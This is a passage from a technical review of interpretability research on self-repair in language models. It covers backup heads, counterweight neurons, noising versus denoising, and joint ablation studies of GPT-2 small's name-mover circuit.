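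A few neurons accounted for a large part of the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in each of four models and ranked the neurons in the last MLP by how much they repaired. In Llama-7B, the top neuron of the MLP's 11,008 compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens tested. The last MLPs of GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M also had small groups of neurons that repaired a lot, so this pattern appears in models trained with and without dropout.

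The top neurons' combined contribution can be larger than the MLP's net repair. About 60% of the neurons barely responded to an ablation, while the others changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out. If the top few add 0.3 and all the rest together subtract 0.2, the MLP has repaired only 0.1. Anti-erasure also doesn't describe all the top neurons, since in Llama-7B only the top one was an eraser on average.

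The neurons that contribute most to self-repair vary from token to token, so a researcher can't switch off a fixed set before every experiment. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens tested. Rushing and Nanda suggest that these neurons may have another function. Researchers had already found suppression neurons, which make particular groups of related words less likely, and which of them were active would depend on the text. Lad and colleagues found that suppression neurons become more common towards the end of a model and outnumber token-promoting neurons in the final layers. This is consistent with the erasure found in the last MLP, but it doesn't show that the same neurons are responsible.

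### Iterative inference

The iterative inference hypothesis, that each layer moves the prediction closer to the right answer, offers a broader explanation. Several heads in different layers may be able to do the same task, such as copying a name. The first one does it and leaves a signal that the task is finished. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal never appears, and a later head does the task instead. This explanation does not involve dropout or require a dedicated backup head.

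To test whether heads respond to such a signal, Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to its own input and ran the model again. Some heads then contributed less to the right token, and their contribution fell further as more of the output was added. Rushing and Nanda call these heads self-repressing. Head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium is a clear example, and its output may contain a signal that its task is done. But other heads contributed more, and some contributed more on some tokens and less on others, so the result supports the hypothesis for only some heads.

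The backup heads in GPT-2 small also fit the idea. They copy names in some ordinary text without any ablation. They also began to do so in the Mary-and-John task when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This shows that the backup heads can do the task from the same information, and that something between that point in the model and the backup heads usually stops them. But giving them this earlier stream is equivalent to removing every head and MLP in between, so it doesn't show that the name movers alone were stopping them. Ahmad and colleagues dispute that such heads take over.

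Other evidence limits how widely the hypothesis can apply. Rushing and Nanda saw no obvious self-repair for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, or for heads that attend to the previous token. They describe this as an informal observation. However, Arthur Conmy's experiment with induction heads in GPT-Neo found some that became useful only after another was removed. Some tasks need several heads to work in order, as when the steering heads in GPT-2 small select a name for the name movers to copy. A later head can't easily redo a step whose output other heads have already used.

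Lad and colleagues also converted the residual stream into a prediction after each layer, and found that this prediction barely approached the final one until about halfway through the model. They suggest that the earlier layers build up information about the text and only the later ones turn it into a prediction. If so, iterative inference may describe the second half of a model better than the first.

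To study how neighbouring layers correct each other, Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer in Llama 3.1 8B would respond to small changes in different parts of the previous layer's output. The layer would cancel some parts almost completely and strengthen others by about half. They propose, but did not test, that one layer adds several possible meanings and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might add hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might keep only millions. GPT-2 lacks this pattern but still repairs itself, so these corrections can't be the general cause of self-repair.

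### Recovery from corrupted text

If layers correct errors in the residual stream, they might also correct errors that come from the input. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers without MLPs to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They replaced some numbers with wrong ones and checked whether the models still predicted the right next number.

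In their 10-layer model, the researchers compared the residual stream at the final token with and without the wrong numbers. When the model still gave the right answer, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 at every layer. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. If the model corrected the error gradually, the similarity should start low and rise, so this looks more like keeping the error out than correcting it later. But they never changed the last number, so the final token started out unaffected and the error could reach it only through attention. The comparison would not have detected corrections at other tokens.

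Garg and Beck also made all eight heads in one layer spread their attention evenly over the preceding text, so they could no longer select particular numbers. With 10% of the numbers corrupted, accuracy averaged 95.3% across the ten layers, compared with 94.9% without the ablation. Other layers may have been able to do the same work, as iterative inference predicts, or each layer may have contributed little to begin with. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations. Garg and Beck call recovery from corrupted text a "related but distinct" problem from recovery after an ablation.

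They describe the recovery as spontaneous because the models had trained only on correct sequences. But both models trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, so they had learned to work with random parts of their calculations missing. Training the same small models without dropout would show whether dropout helped them recover.

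## True-or-false neurons in four chat models

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted. In their account, other components already counteract a part in the intact model, in proportion to the strength of its signal. Removing the part ends this counteraction, and nothing switches on. Earlier studies had removed a signal in one step, which can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds gradually. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in several steps and found that most of the components they examined responded gradually, though some of these behave much like backups.

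### Judging statements true or false

The four models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether it was true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in a single fact, such as "The Louvre is in Paris" and "The Louvre is in Rome". For each model, Ahmad and colleagues kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. They measured the margin between the two answers, which is the average logit of the right answer's tokens (such as "True" and "true") minus the average logit of the wrong answer's.

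Ahmad and colleagues studied parts much smaller than a head or a layer, which they call directions. Most were single MLP neurons, and the rest were single output channels of attention heads or fixed combinations of channels or neurons. A direction always adds the same pattern to the residual stream, in varying amounts, so a researcher can tell from the weights which words it makes more or less likely. They looked for directions that strongly affect the likelihood of words about truth or falsity, in any language. For example, one Llama neuron makes "true" and "yes" more likely and "false" less likely.

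In each model, one or two such neurons had a very large effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues call them the core. To measure their importance, they gave the core neurons the activations they had on the other statement in the pair. The margins below are totals for the two statements:

| Model | Core neurons | Normal margin | Margin after the swap | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
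| Gemma | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the core carries about half of the total effect. But a swap both removes the core's signal and inserts the opposite one. If the margin falls steadily as the signal changes, removing the signal alone would reduce the margin by only a little over a quarter.

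### The dose scale

Ahmad and colleagues describe any change to a core neuron as a dose of its normal signal. Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint, 3, favours neither answer. If *a* is the neuron's normal activation on a statement, *m* is the midpoint for the pair and *v* is the value the researcher inserts, the dose is:

dose = (v − m) / (a − m)

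For the true statement, inserting 5 gives a dose of +1, the normal signal. Inserting 3 gives a dose of 0, which is no signal, and inserting 1 gives −1, the signal for the opposite answer. Inserting 4 would give +½, half of the normal signal.

Ordinary ablation also inserts a value, so it too has a dose, but the researcher doesn't choose it. To see what the dose might be, take a second pair of statements on which the neuron's activations are 4.2 and 3.4. The midpoint of this pair is 3.8, and the average of all four activations is 3.4. Ablating the neuron on the *true* statement in each pair would give these doses:

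| Inserted value | First pair (5 and 1) | Second pair (4.2 and 3.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation: 0 | −1.5 | −9.5 |
| Mean ablation: 3.4 | +0.2 | −1 |
| Resample ablation, if the other statement gives 5 | +1 | +3 |
| Resample ablation, if the other statement gives 1 | −1 | −7 |

Mean ablation nearly removes the signal in the first pair but fully reverses it in the second. Resample ablation can leave the signal unchanged, strengthen it or reverse it, depending on which statement the researcher draws. Zero ablation reverses the signal in both pairs. But on the first pair's *false* statement, where the normal activation is 1, zero ablation would give a dose of +1.5 and so strengthen the signal it was supposed to remove.

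Mean ablation gives an average dose of zero if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but it can still give a large dose on a single pair, especially when the neuron's two activations are close together. In the four chat models, the largest dose had a magnitude of 5.1. The problem also affects the name movers in GPT-2 small, where mean ablation gave a dose outside the range from −1 to +1 on 8% of sentence pairs for head 9.9 and 40% for head 9.6.

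These differences might explain some of the variation in self-repair that Rushing and Nanda saw between tokens. If later components respond in proportion to the dose, they will appear to compensate a lot on one token and very little on the next, even though their connection to the ablated part is the same. Ahmad and colleagues haven't tested this on the heads that Rushing and Nanda ablated.

### Counterweights and relays

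To measure how a later direction responds, Ahmad and colleagues combined two interventions:

1. Set the core to a chosen dose and record the model's margin.
2. Keep the core at that dose, but give the later direction the activation it has on the partner statement when the core is at the same dose there.
3. Record how far the margin falls. This is the direction's contribution, *E*.

*E* is positive if the direction was supporting the right answer and negative if it was opposing it. *E* is a total effect, because everything downstream of the direction can respond.

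When they repeated this at different doses, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

E = own + γ × dose

Here *own* is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ is how much its contribution changes with the core's signal. A direction is a counterweight if its slope is negative, meaning that it contributes less when the core's signal is stronger, and a relay if its slope is positive.

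Three of the fitted lines show how different these directions can be. The values are averages for true and false statements:

| Neuron | Fitted line | Dose +1 | Dose 0 | Dose −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 38, neuron 7088 (counterweight) | −0.195 − 0.653 × dose | −0.85 | −0.20 | +0.46 |
| Mistral, layer 24, neuron 4907 (counterweight) | 0.095 − 0.093 × dose | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| Qwen, layer 27, neuron 15192 (relay) | 0.149 + 0.049 × dose | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

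The Gemma neuron mainly raises the word "wrong". In the intact model, it contributes −0.85 to the right answer. As the core's signal weakens, this contribution rises to −0.20 at a dose of 0. It reaches zero at a dose of about −0.3 and +0.46 at −1. The contribution follows the same line throughout, although comparing only the first and last values might suggest that the neuron's function had changed.

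The line is only approximate. The Gemma neuron's measured contributions averaged −1.07 at a dose of +1 and +0.54 at −1, so its response was larger than the line implies.

The Mistral neuron is harder to reconcile with the idea that compensation is the end of an opposition. According to its fitted line, it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and supports the right answer once the core's signal is gone. It is therefore a backup component by the definition used for language models so far. Ahmad and colleagues would explain its behaviour as a balance between the support for the right answer it gets from elsewhere in the model (+0.095) and the core's signal, which cancels that support (−0.093).

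A counterweight therefore opposes the core's signal but doesn't necessarily oppose the right answer. In the invented examples from the beginning, the backup head B and the opposing head C would both be counterweights if their contributions changed gradually, because both contribute more when A contributes less. But before the ablation, B already supports the right answer, while C opposes it. A negative slope alone can't show which kind a researcher has found.

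### How well the lines fit

Eighty-one directions were late enough in the models to respond to the core. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the other 13 had slopes close to zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The proportions varied between models. All 18 reliable slopes in Llama were negative, while Mistral had 11 counterweights and eight relays. Because Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions by their vocabulary, these proportions may not hold for the rest of each model.

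For Ahmad and colleagues' argument, the shape of the response matters more than the number of counterweights. If a component switches on after losing the core's signal, its contribution should stay flat up to some threshold and then rise, whereas it should change steadily if the component responds in proportion to the signal. They fitted their lines using doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model.

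This result required letting *own* differ between true and false statements while keeping the slope the same. With one value of *own* for both, the lines for Mistral predicted the new measurements less accurately than each direction's average would have.

The new doses also lie between those used for fitting, so almost any smooth curve would have done fairly well. A slightly bent curve had about a sixth of the straight line's squared error, and joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments also did better than the line. Allowing for the bend changed the slopes by only about 0.6% to 2.5%. The experiment is good evidence that these directions respond gradually, but it doesn't show that the response is exactly linear. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses began to level off.

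In the three models with two core neurons, changing both together affected the later directions more than changing either alone. At low doses, the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this to the unchanged core neuron, which still carries part of the signal when they change only one. Compensation can therefore also depend on how much of a distributed signal the researcher alters.

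### Finding the connection in the weights

If the opposition exists before an ablation, we should be able to find some sign of it without running the model. Ahmad and colleagues compared the pattern a core neuron writes to the residual stream with the pattern each later direction reads from it, and checked whether the two matched better than they would for 2,000 random readers in the same layer.

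Directions with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models, where 1 means identical orderings. A researcher could use this to list the components most likely to respond before removing anything.

However, the match doesn't indicate whether a slope is positive or negative, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also predicts the size of a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope. Ahmad and colleagues therefore claim only that the weights show roughly how strongly a direction is connected to the core, not the slope itself. The measure would miss connections that work by changing where an attention head attends.

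### Other explanations for the response

The final normalization step could produce some of the same changes by rescaling everything left in the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues checked one prominent counterweight in each of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and found that rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change in its contribution. Rescaling also can't turn an opposing contribution into a supporting one, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number.

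This is consistent with the larger normalization effects that Rushing and Nanda reported. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, but these experiments replaced the core's signal with the opposite one, sometimes at several times its normal strength. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, the replacement made the vector longer.

Ahmad and colleagues also disturbed the models in a different way, by training small changes to the outputs of many attention heads and MLPs to push the answer towards true or false. Of 31 directions that had been inactive or opposed to the right answer, 15 came to support it under the swap, under the trained changes and under both together. The response therefore isn't specific to swapping the core neurons, though the other 16 directions responded less consistently.

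Instruction tuning didn't create the counterweights either, since the base versions of the four models showed the same response. By one of Ahmad and colleagues' estimates, the compensation was fairly modest. The counterweights restored 11% to 27% of the lost margin in the base versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, but only 6% to 11% in the chat versions.

### The name movers in GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues returned to the sentences about Mary and John to test the idea on components they hadn't selected themselves. They treated two of the name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, as the core and made each pair of sentences by swapping the names. Ten heads from the published circuit were in later layers and could respond.

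Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights:

| Heads | Role in the circuit | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative head | −0.89 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.05 |
| 10.2, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Backup heads | −0.13 to −0.02 |
| 11.6 | Classed as a backup by Ahmad and colleagues | −0.06 |

Head 10.7, which performs copy suppression, responded about seven times as strongly as any other head. That fits the idea of a standing opposition well, because 10.7 suppresses the name that the name movers promote. But head 10.0, which normally helps to supply the right name, is also a counterweight. Its negative slope means that it supplies the name more strongly when the other two name movers supply it less.

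Two of the three exceptions, backup heads 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes indistinguishable from zero. The third was 11.10, the other negative head, whose contribution followed a curve. Ahmad and colleagues suspected it was reacting mainly to changes in 10.7. When they controlled 10.7 along with the core, the response of 11.10 became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled. A component's response to a signal can thus depend on another component in between.

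The weights again gave some indication of the size of the slopes, but only the weights that determine where each head attends, not those that determine what it copies. This agrees with the earlier finding by McDougall and colleagues that the name movers' output changes the attention of both negative and backup heads.

The result is sensitive to how the researchers fit the lines, because there are only ten heads. When they left out the measurements from the intact model, two of the seven heads no longer met their criteria. One head that came before the core, and so couldn't have responded to it, met the criteria.

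### Opposition in intact models

Other work confirms that components often oppose each other in intact models. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up the contributions of individual neurons and attention channels to the predicted token's logit in 18 such models. The contributions that lowered the logit totaled a median of seven times the net contribution. For example, if some components raised the logit by 8 and others lowered it by 7, the net contribution would be 1 and the opposition would be seven times that.

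The opposing contributions may be a side effect of carrying information between layers and keeping it organized, and Oskin doesn't regard them as a rival circuit. The finding shows plenty of opposition that an ablation could reduce, but it doesn't show that any particular component would oppose less if another were removed.

Patrawala and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the response is gradual. As they strengthened one layer's output, the next layer's opposition increased almost linearly. A counterweight responds similarly, although this pattern involves whole layers. It can't explain the counterweights in GPT-2, where the pattern is absent.

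### Compensation without training for damage

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a model can develop self-repair without being damaged during training, whether by dropout or by the "natural dropout" proposed by McGrath and colleagues. It only needs components that respond to one another in normal use. Training could favour such components for other reasons, such as preventing overconfidence, and they would appear to compensate when a researcher later removed a signal.

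Comparing the models weakly supports the same conclusion. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, but the four chat models probably weren't, since Liu and colleagues report that developers don't use it for large modern language models. Counterweights appeared in all five models. Because the models also differ in size, design and task, we can't tell whether dropout makes counterweights stronger or more common.

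The account also limits what ordinary ablation can reveal. Zero and mean ablation give the core the same value on true and false statements, so later directions no longer receive information from the core about whether a statement is true. Ablation can therefore remove any opposition that depends on this information, but it can't turn that opposition into support. If a component does support the right answer after such an ablation, as head 10.7 did when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, it must have received the information by another route.

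The evidence for the four chat models comes from one task and one position in the text, where the model answers "True" or "False". Ahmad and colleagues chose directions with a readable connection to those words, but components without one could be just as important and might respond quite differently. They also didn't measure all the self-repair in these models, so they can't say how much of it their counterweights explain.

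They also acknowledge that some components might really switch on. A dormant backup like those Gong and colleagues describe wouldn't follow the law. To look for one, a researcher could weaken a core signal slightly and then remove it completely. A counterweight should respond to both changes, while a dormant backup should respond only to the removal.

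## The GPT-2 circuit measured again with joint ablations

If other heads can hide the effect of an ablation, a researcher can ablate those heads too, or test the original head in a run where the others have little information they can use to compensate. In 2026, two groups did this with the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between "Mary" and "John". Both found that single ablations had badly underestimated the importance of some heads in the circuit, and one of the three name movers had even looked harmful. But the two studies seem to disagree about whether three of the eight backup heads respond when the name movers are ablated.

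### Two causes that are each enough

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that most causal experiments on neural networks rely on a simple test of whether the outcome would have been different without the supposed cause. This test, which goes back to David Hume, fails when a backup exists.

Suppose two pumps keep a cellar dry, and either could do it alone. If both are running, the cellar stays dry when one is stopped, so neither passes the test. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In standard usage, according to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), an overdetermining cause contributes to an effect without being necessary for it. In a case of preemption, only one pump runs, and the other has a switch that starts it when the water rises. The cellar still stays dry when the running pump is stopped, although that pump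 was doing all the pumping. In a neural network, two pumps running together correspond to shared coding with capacity to spare, and the pump with the switch corresponds to a backup component.

Both arrangements behave like an OR gate, which is how Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads. Denoising can therefore reveal components that noising misses. In the cellar, denoising would mean starting with a flooded floor and both pumps disconnected, then connecting one. Either pump would dry the cellar, even one that had never run before, so denoising can show that a component is able to do a job without showing that it normally does.

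Mueller also warns against assuming that if A affects B and B affects C, then A affects C. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker survived because of ducking, and ducked because of the boulder, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, in complete self-repair, an ablation changes a later head and the right answer depends on that change, but the model would also have given the right answer without the ablation.

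A component can thus strongly affect other components while barely changing the output. Researchers can find such components by measuring the effect on an internal activation instead of the output. Mueller did this for a feature that helps a small Pythia model continue numbered lists. An earlier study had found the feature but not what produced it. Mueller traced it back through patterns that detect single numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. The search also found patterns for a citation format common in the test data, so this approach can turn up irrelevant patterns as well as missing steps.

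### The gap between noising and denoising

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how far the two directions of patching disagree. For each head, they compared the score *Y* in four runs, which combine a clean or corrupted prompt with a clean or corrupted output from the head:

noising effect = Y(clean prompt, clean head) − Y(clean prompt, corrupted head)

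denoising effect = Y(corrupted prompt, clean head) − Y(corrupted prompt, corrupted head)

The interaction effect is the difference between them, so:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction effect

This is true by definition, but it shows what a noising experiment mixes together. The denoising effect is what the head adds while the rest of the model works on the corrupted prompt, and the interaction is how much that changes when the rest works on the clean one. (The denoising effect isn't a direct effect, because later components can still respond to the head.)

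For the simplest arrangements of two components, with a score of 1 for the right output and 0 otherwise in the gates, patching one component gives these results:

| Arrangement | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either component is enough (OR) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| The output needs both (AND) | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Each simply adds 1 to the score | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then measured all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The corrupted sentence in each pair used the same template with three unrelated names. The score was the logit difference, and the numbers in brackets are ranks:

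| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 (3) | −0.443 | 0.378 (10) |
| 10.10 | Backup head | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 5.5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 10.7 | Negative head | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

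When the researchers insert head 9.9's clean output into a run about other people, the logit difference rises by 2.575. When they corrupt its output in a normal run, the logit difference falls by only 0.294, about a ninth as much. Head 9.6 is one of the main heads that supply the right name, but corrupting it improves the answer. A researcher who relied on this kind of corruption, called noising, would therefore class it among the three most harmful heads in the model.

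These are averages over many sentences. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across sentences was larger than its average.

A negative interaction doesn't prove that another head can do the same job. Copy suppression might explain part of the interaction, because the negative heads can only suppress a name that appears earlier in the text, and "Mary" normally doesn't appear in the corrupted sentence. Denoising a name mover would then boost "Mary" in a sentence where the negative heads can't reduce the boost, whereas they can reduce it in the clean sentence. Vaidyanathan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

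### What each ranking misses

The size of the interaction depends on three things: how far the head's output moves between the two prompts, how far everything else that reaches the later layers moves, and how strongly those layers combine the two. In symbols:

interaction = δ_headᵀ H δ_rest

The two δ terms are the changes, and *H* describes the curvature of the later layers, averaged over the states between the four runs. If the later layers just add the two changes, *H* is zero, and noising and denoising give the same result. They also give nearly the same result when the prompts are very similar.

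To compare the rankings, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. In GPT-2 small, the results were:

| Task | Difference between the two prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a verb to its subject | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Choosing between two names | The two names swap places | 0.919 |
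| Completing a range of years with a later year | The starting year becomes 01 | 0.513 |
| Choosing between two names | All the names change | 0.509 |

The disagreement can be greater in larger models. The correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium when all the names changed, and to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on the range of years.

Noising underrates the heads that supply the name. It ranked 9.9 and 9.6 lower than denoising did, and it also moved the four backup heads that most resemble name movers from ranks between 4 and 12 under denoising to ranks between 15 and 128. Denoising underrates the earlier heads that detect the repeated name. Noising placed all nine of these in its top 26, but denoising placed only head 5.5 in its top 26. Their signal is of little use in a run where no name occurs twice, because the later heads that act on it have no repeated name to avoid.

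With a more similar prompt, the rankings agree but are still wrong. When the corrupted sentence only swaps "Mary" and "John", one name still occurs twice in both sentences, so noising misses the detection heads too, and head 5.5 drops from second place to outside the top 26.

Researchers may not notice these problems if they test their methods on artificial models. Some benchmarks use transformers compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction anywhere in 99 of 129 such models. A method could therefore do well on these benchmarks and still fail on a model trained on text.

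### Removing groups of heads

A head's interaction with the whole model doesn't identify its partner. For that, a researcher needs joint ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the excess of the joint loss over the separate losses a cross-interaction. It was 1.4 in the invented example of heads A and B. A positive value means that each part matters more once the other has gone. (This is the opposite of the sign in the previous tables, where a negative interaction goes with an OR gate.)

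Joint ablation can give odd results for large groups too. Corrupting the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted, because those heads then shifted the output towards the wrong name. Whether they help or harm therefore depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

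The method also found overlap in GPT-2 small's circuit for the task with a range of years. Removing one early MLP lowered the score by 0.374, and removing the next lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. The study that first described this circuit had not tested for overlap by removing combinations of parts.

The four heads that steer the name movers away from "John" depend on the nine detection heads before them. Unlike the pairs above, all 36 pairs between these two groups had negative cross-interactions, as an AND gate would, because a steering head has less to pass on once a detection head is ablated.

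### Scoring heads by how much their effect grows

Gong and colleagues designed a search for backups that doesn't test every combination. Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set of primary heads that the researcher already knows about, here the three name movers:

1. Remove each of the other 141 heads on its own and record how much the model's output changes.
2. Remove all three name movers and treat this damaged model as the new baseline.
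3. Remove each of the other heads from the damaged model and record the change again.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3.

A head scores highly if it matters more without the name movers than with them. The size of a change covers the whole vocabulary, not just "Mary" and "John". If removing a head changes the logit of token *i* by *vᵢ*, and the intact model gives that token the probability *pᵢ*, the size is:

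E = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

Here *v̄* is the average change, weighted by the same probabilities. Subtracting it removes any change that raises or lowers every logit equally, since such a change doesn't affect the prediction. The researcher doesn't need to know the right answer to compute this measure.

The subtraction in step 4 can also distinguish a backup head from one that stops opposing. In the earlier invented examples, removing A raises the effect of removing the backup head B from 0.5 to 1.9, so B's score is positive. Removing A shrinks the effect of removing the opposing head C from 1.4 to zero, so C's score is negative. The cross-interaction is 1.4 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Gong and colleagues saw the same contrast in GPT-2 small. When they instead ranked heads by the change in their direct contributions, the negative head 10.7 repeatedly appeared among the top eight.

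Their proof that a dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head uses a simple model:

output = base + [q + (1 − q)b] × w

The primary path sets *q* to 1 when it works and 0 when it is gone. The backup's activation is *b*, normally 1, and *w* is the contribution to the answer. When *q* is 1, *b* drops out of the formula, so changing *b* has no effect. When *q* is 0, the backup supplies all of *w*.

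### How well the search works

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight documented backup heads. Their measure was the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guessing:

| How the ranking scores each head | Result |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing it from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best of three gradient-based estimates in the intact model | 0.665 |
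| Effect of removing it once the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in that effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

How the score changes after the removal matters more than its exact value. When Gong and colleagues measured the same difference with the gradient-based estimate, it rose from 0.665 to 0.938.

They also checked whether removing any three heads would expose the backups. From 5,000 random sets of three, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in overall change to the output. Using these as the primary set gave an average of only 0.40. The search therefore depends on which heads the researcher removes, not just on how much removing them damages the task.

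The 0.941 score is less impressive than it looks, because only eight of the 141 heads are backups. The method ranked four of them in its top eight and six in its top 20. Wang and colleagues had also found the backups by removing the name movers, which favours methods that do the same. To check for this bias, Gong and colleagues used only the intact model to select five likely backups, which were heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on these heads, and single ablation scored 0.444.

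The real backups are detectable in the intact model. A ranking of heads by how closely their activity rises and falls with the name movers' activity scored 0.93 on the eight documented backups. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only scores computed from one head at a time.

Adding the method's top eight heads to a circuit that lacked backups made the circuit behave more like the whole model. Gong and colleagues measured incompleteness as the gap between how much the model loses and how much the circuit loses when the name movers are removed. Adding the eight heads reduced it from 0.47 to 0.24. The documented circuit scored 0.30, and adding random heads gave 0.50. Adding the heads with the largest effects in the damaged model instead reduced it to 0.18, although only one of those heads was a documented backup. A low incompleteness score therefore doesn't show that a researcher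 has found the right heads.

The advantage is less clear in other models. Gong and colleagues took the four strongest induction heads in each of eight models as the primary set and removed them together with the ten heads that each method ranked highest. Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random heads in all eight models, including three Pythia models trained without dropout. But removing the heads chosen by ordinary single ablation did even more damage in three of the eight, and a gradient-based method did slightly better than conditional co-ablation on average.

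### Three backup heads that barely change

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the same eight backup heads before and after corrupting the name movers. The effects are falls in the logit difference when they corrupted the head:

| Backup head | Name movers intact | Name movers corrupted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| 9.0 | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| 10.1 | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
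| 9.7 | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
| 11.9 | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| 10.6 | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| 10.2 | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
| 11.2 | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |

Heads 10.10, 9.0 and 10.1 hardly change, and they are three of the four that most resemble name movers. This seems to conflict with the high score that Gong and colleagues report for finding the backups by their growth. But the studies differ in what they inserted and what they measured:

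| Study | Replacement for a removed head's output | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Average over sentences with unrelated names | Direct effect on the logit difference after the removal |
| Gong and colleagues | Zero | Growth in the total effect on all the logits |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Output on one sentence with unrelated names | Change in the total effect on the logit difference |

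Wang and colleagues labelled a head a backup if it had a large enough effect after the name movers were removed, even if that effect hadn't grown. A head that had always helped to supply the name would qualify, and the three unchanged heads may be of this kind. Head 9.0 almost certainly is, because it comes too early in the model to be affected by the removal.

Gong and colleagues rank heads by growth, so their ranking can be good even if several of the eight heads barely grow, provided most other heads grow less or shrink. The choice of replacement probably isn't the main reason for the difference, since their result stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 when they used averages, random samples or artificial noise instead of zero. However, they drew their random samples from any position in any sentence rather than from the matching position in a paired sentence.

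The results agree for the eight heads as a group. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, the average effect on the logit difference of removing one head rose from 0.046 to 0.102. In the table above, it rose from 0.056 to 0.189, with head 11.2 alone accounting for more than half of the increase. Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers and then held all eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so some of the backups must have been responding in a way that helped.

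The term "backup head" therefore seems to cover two arrangements. Heads 10.2 and 11.2 contribute much more to the right answer once the name movers are ablated. Head 9.0 is better described as an example of shared coding. The classification of heads 10.10 and 10.1 is less certain, because a head can contribute more directly while later heads offset the increase, leaving its total effect unchanged. Settling this would require measuring the direct and total effects of the same heads on the same sentences with the same replacement values.

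### Averaging over many lesions

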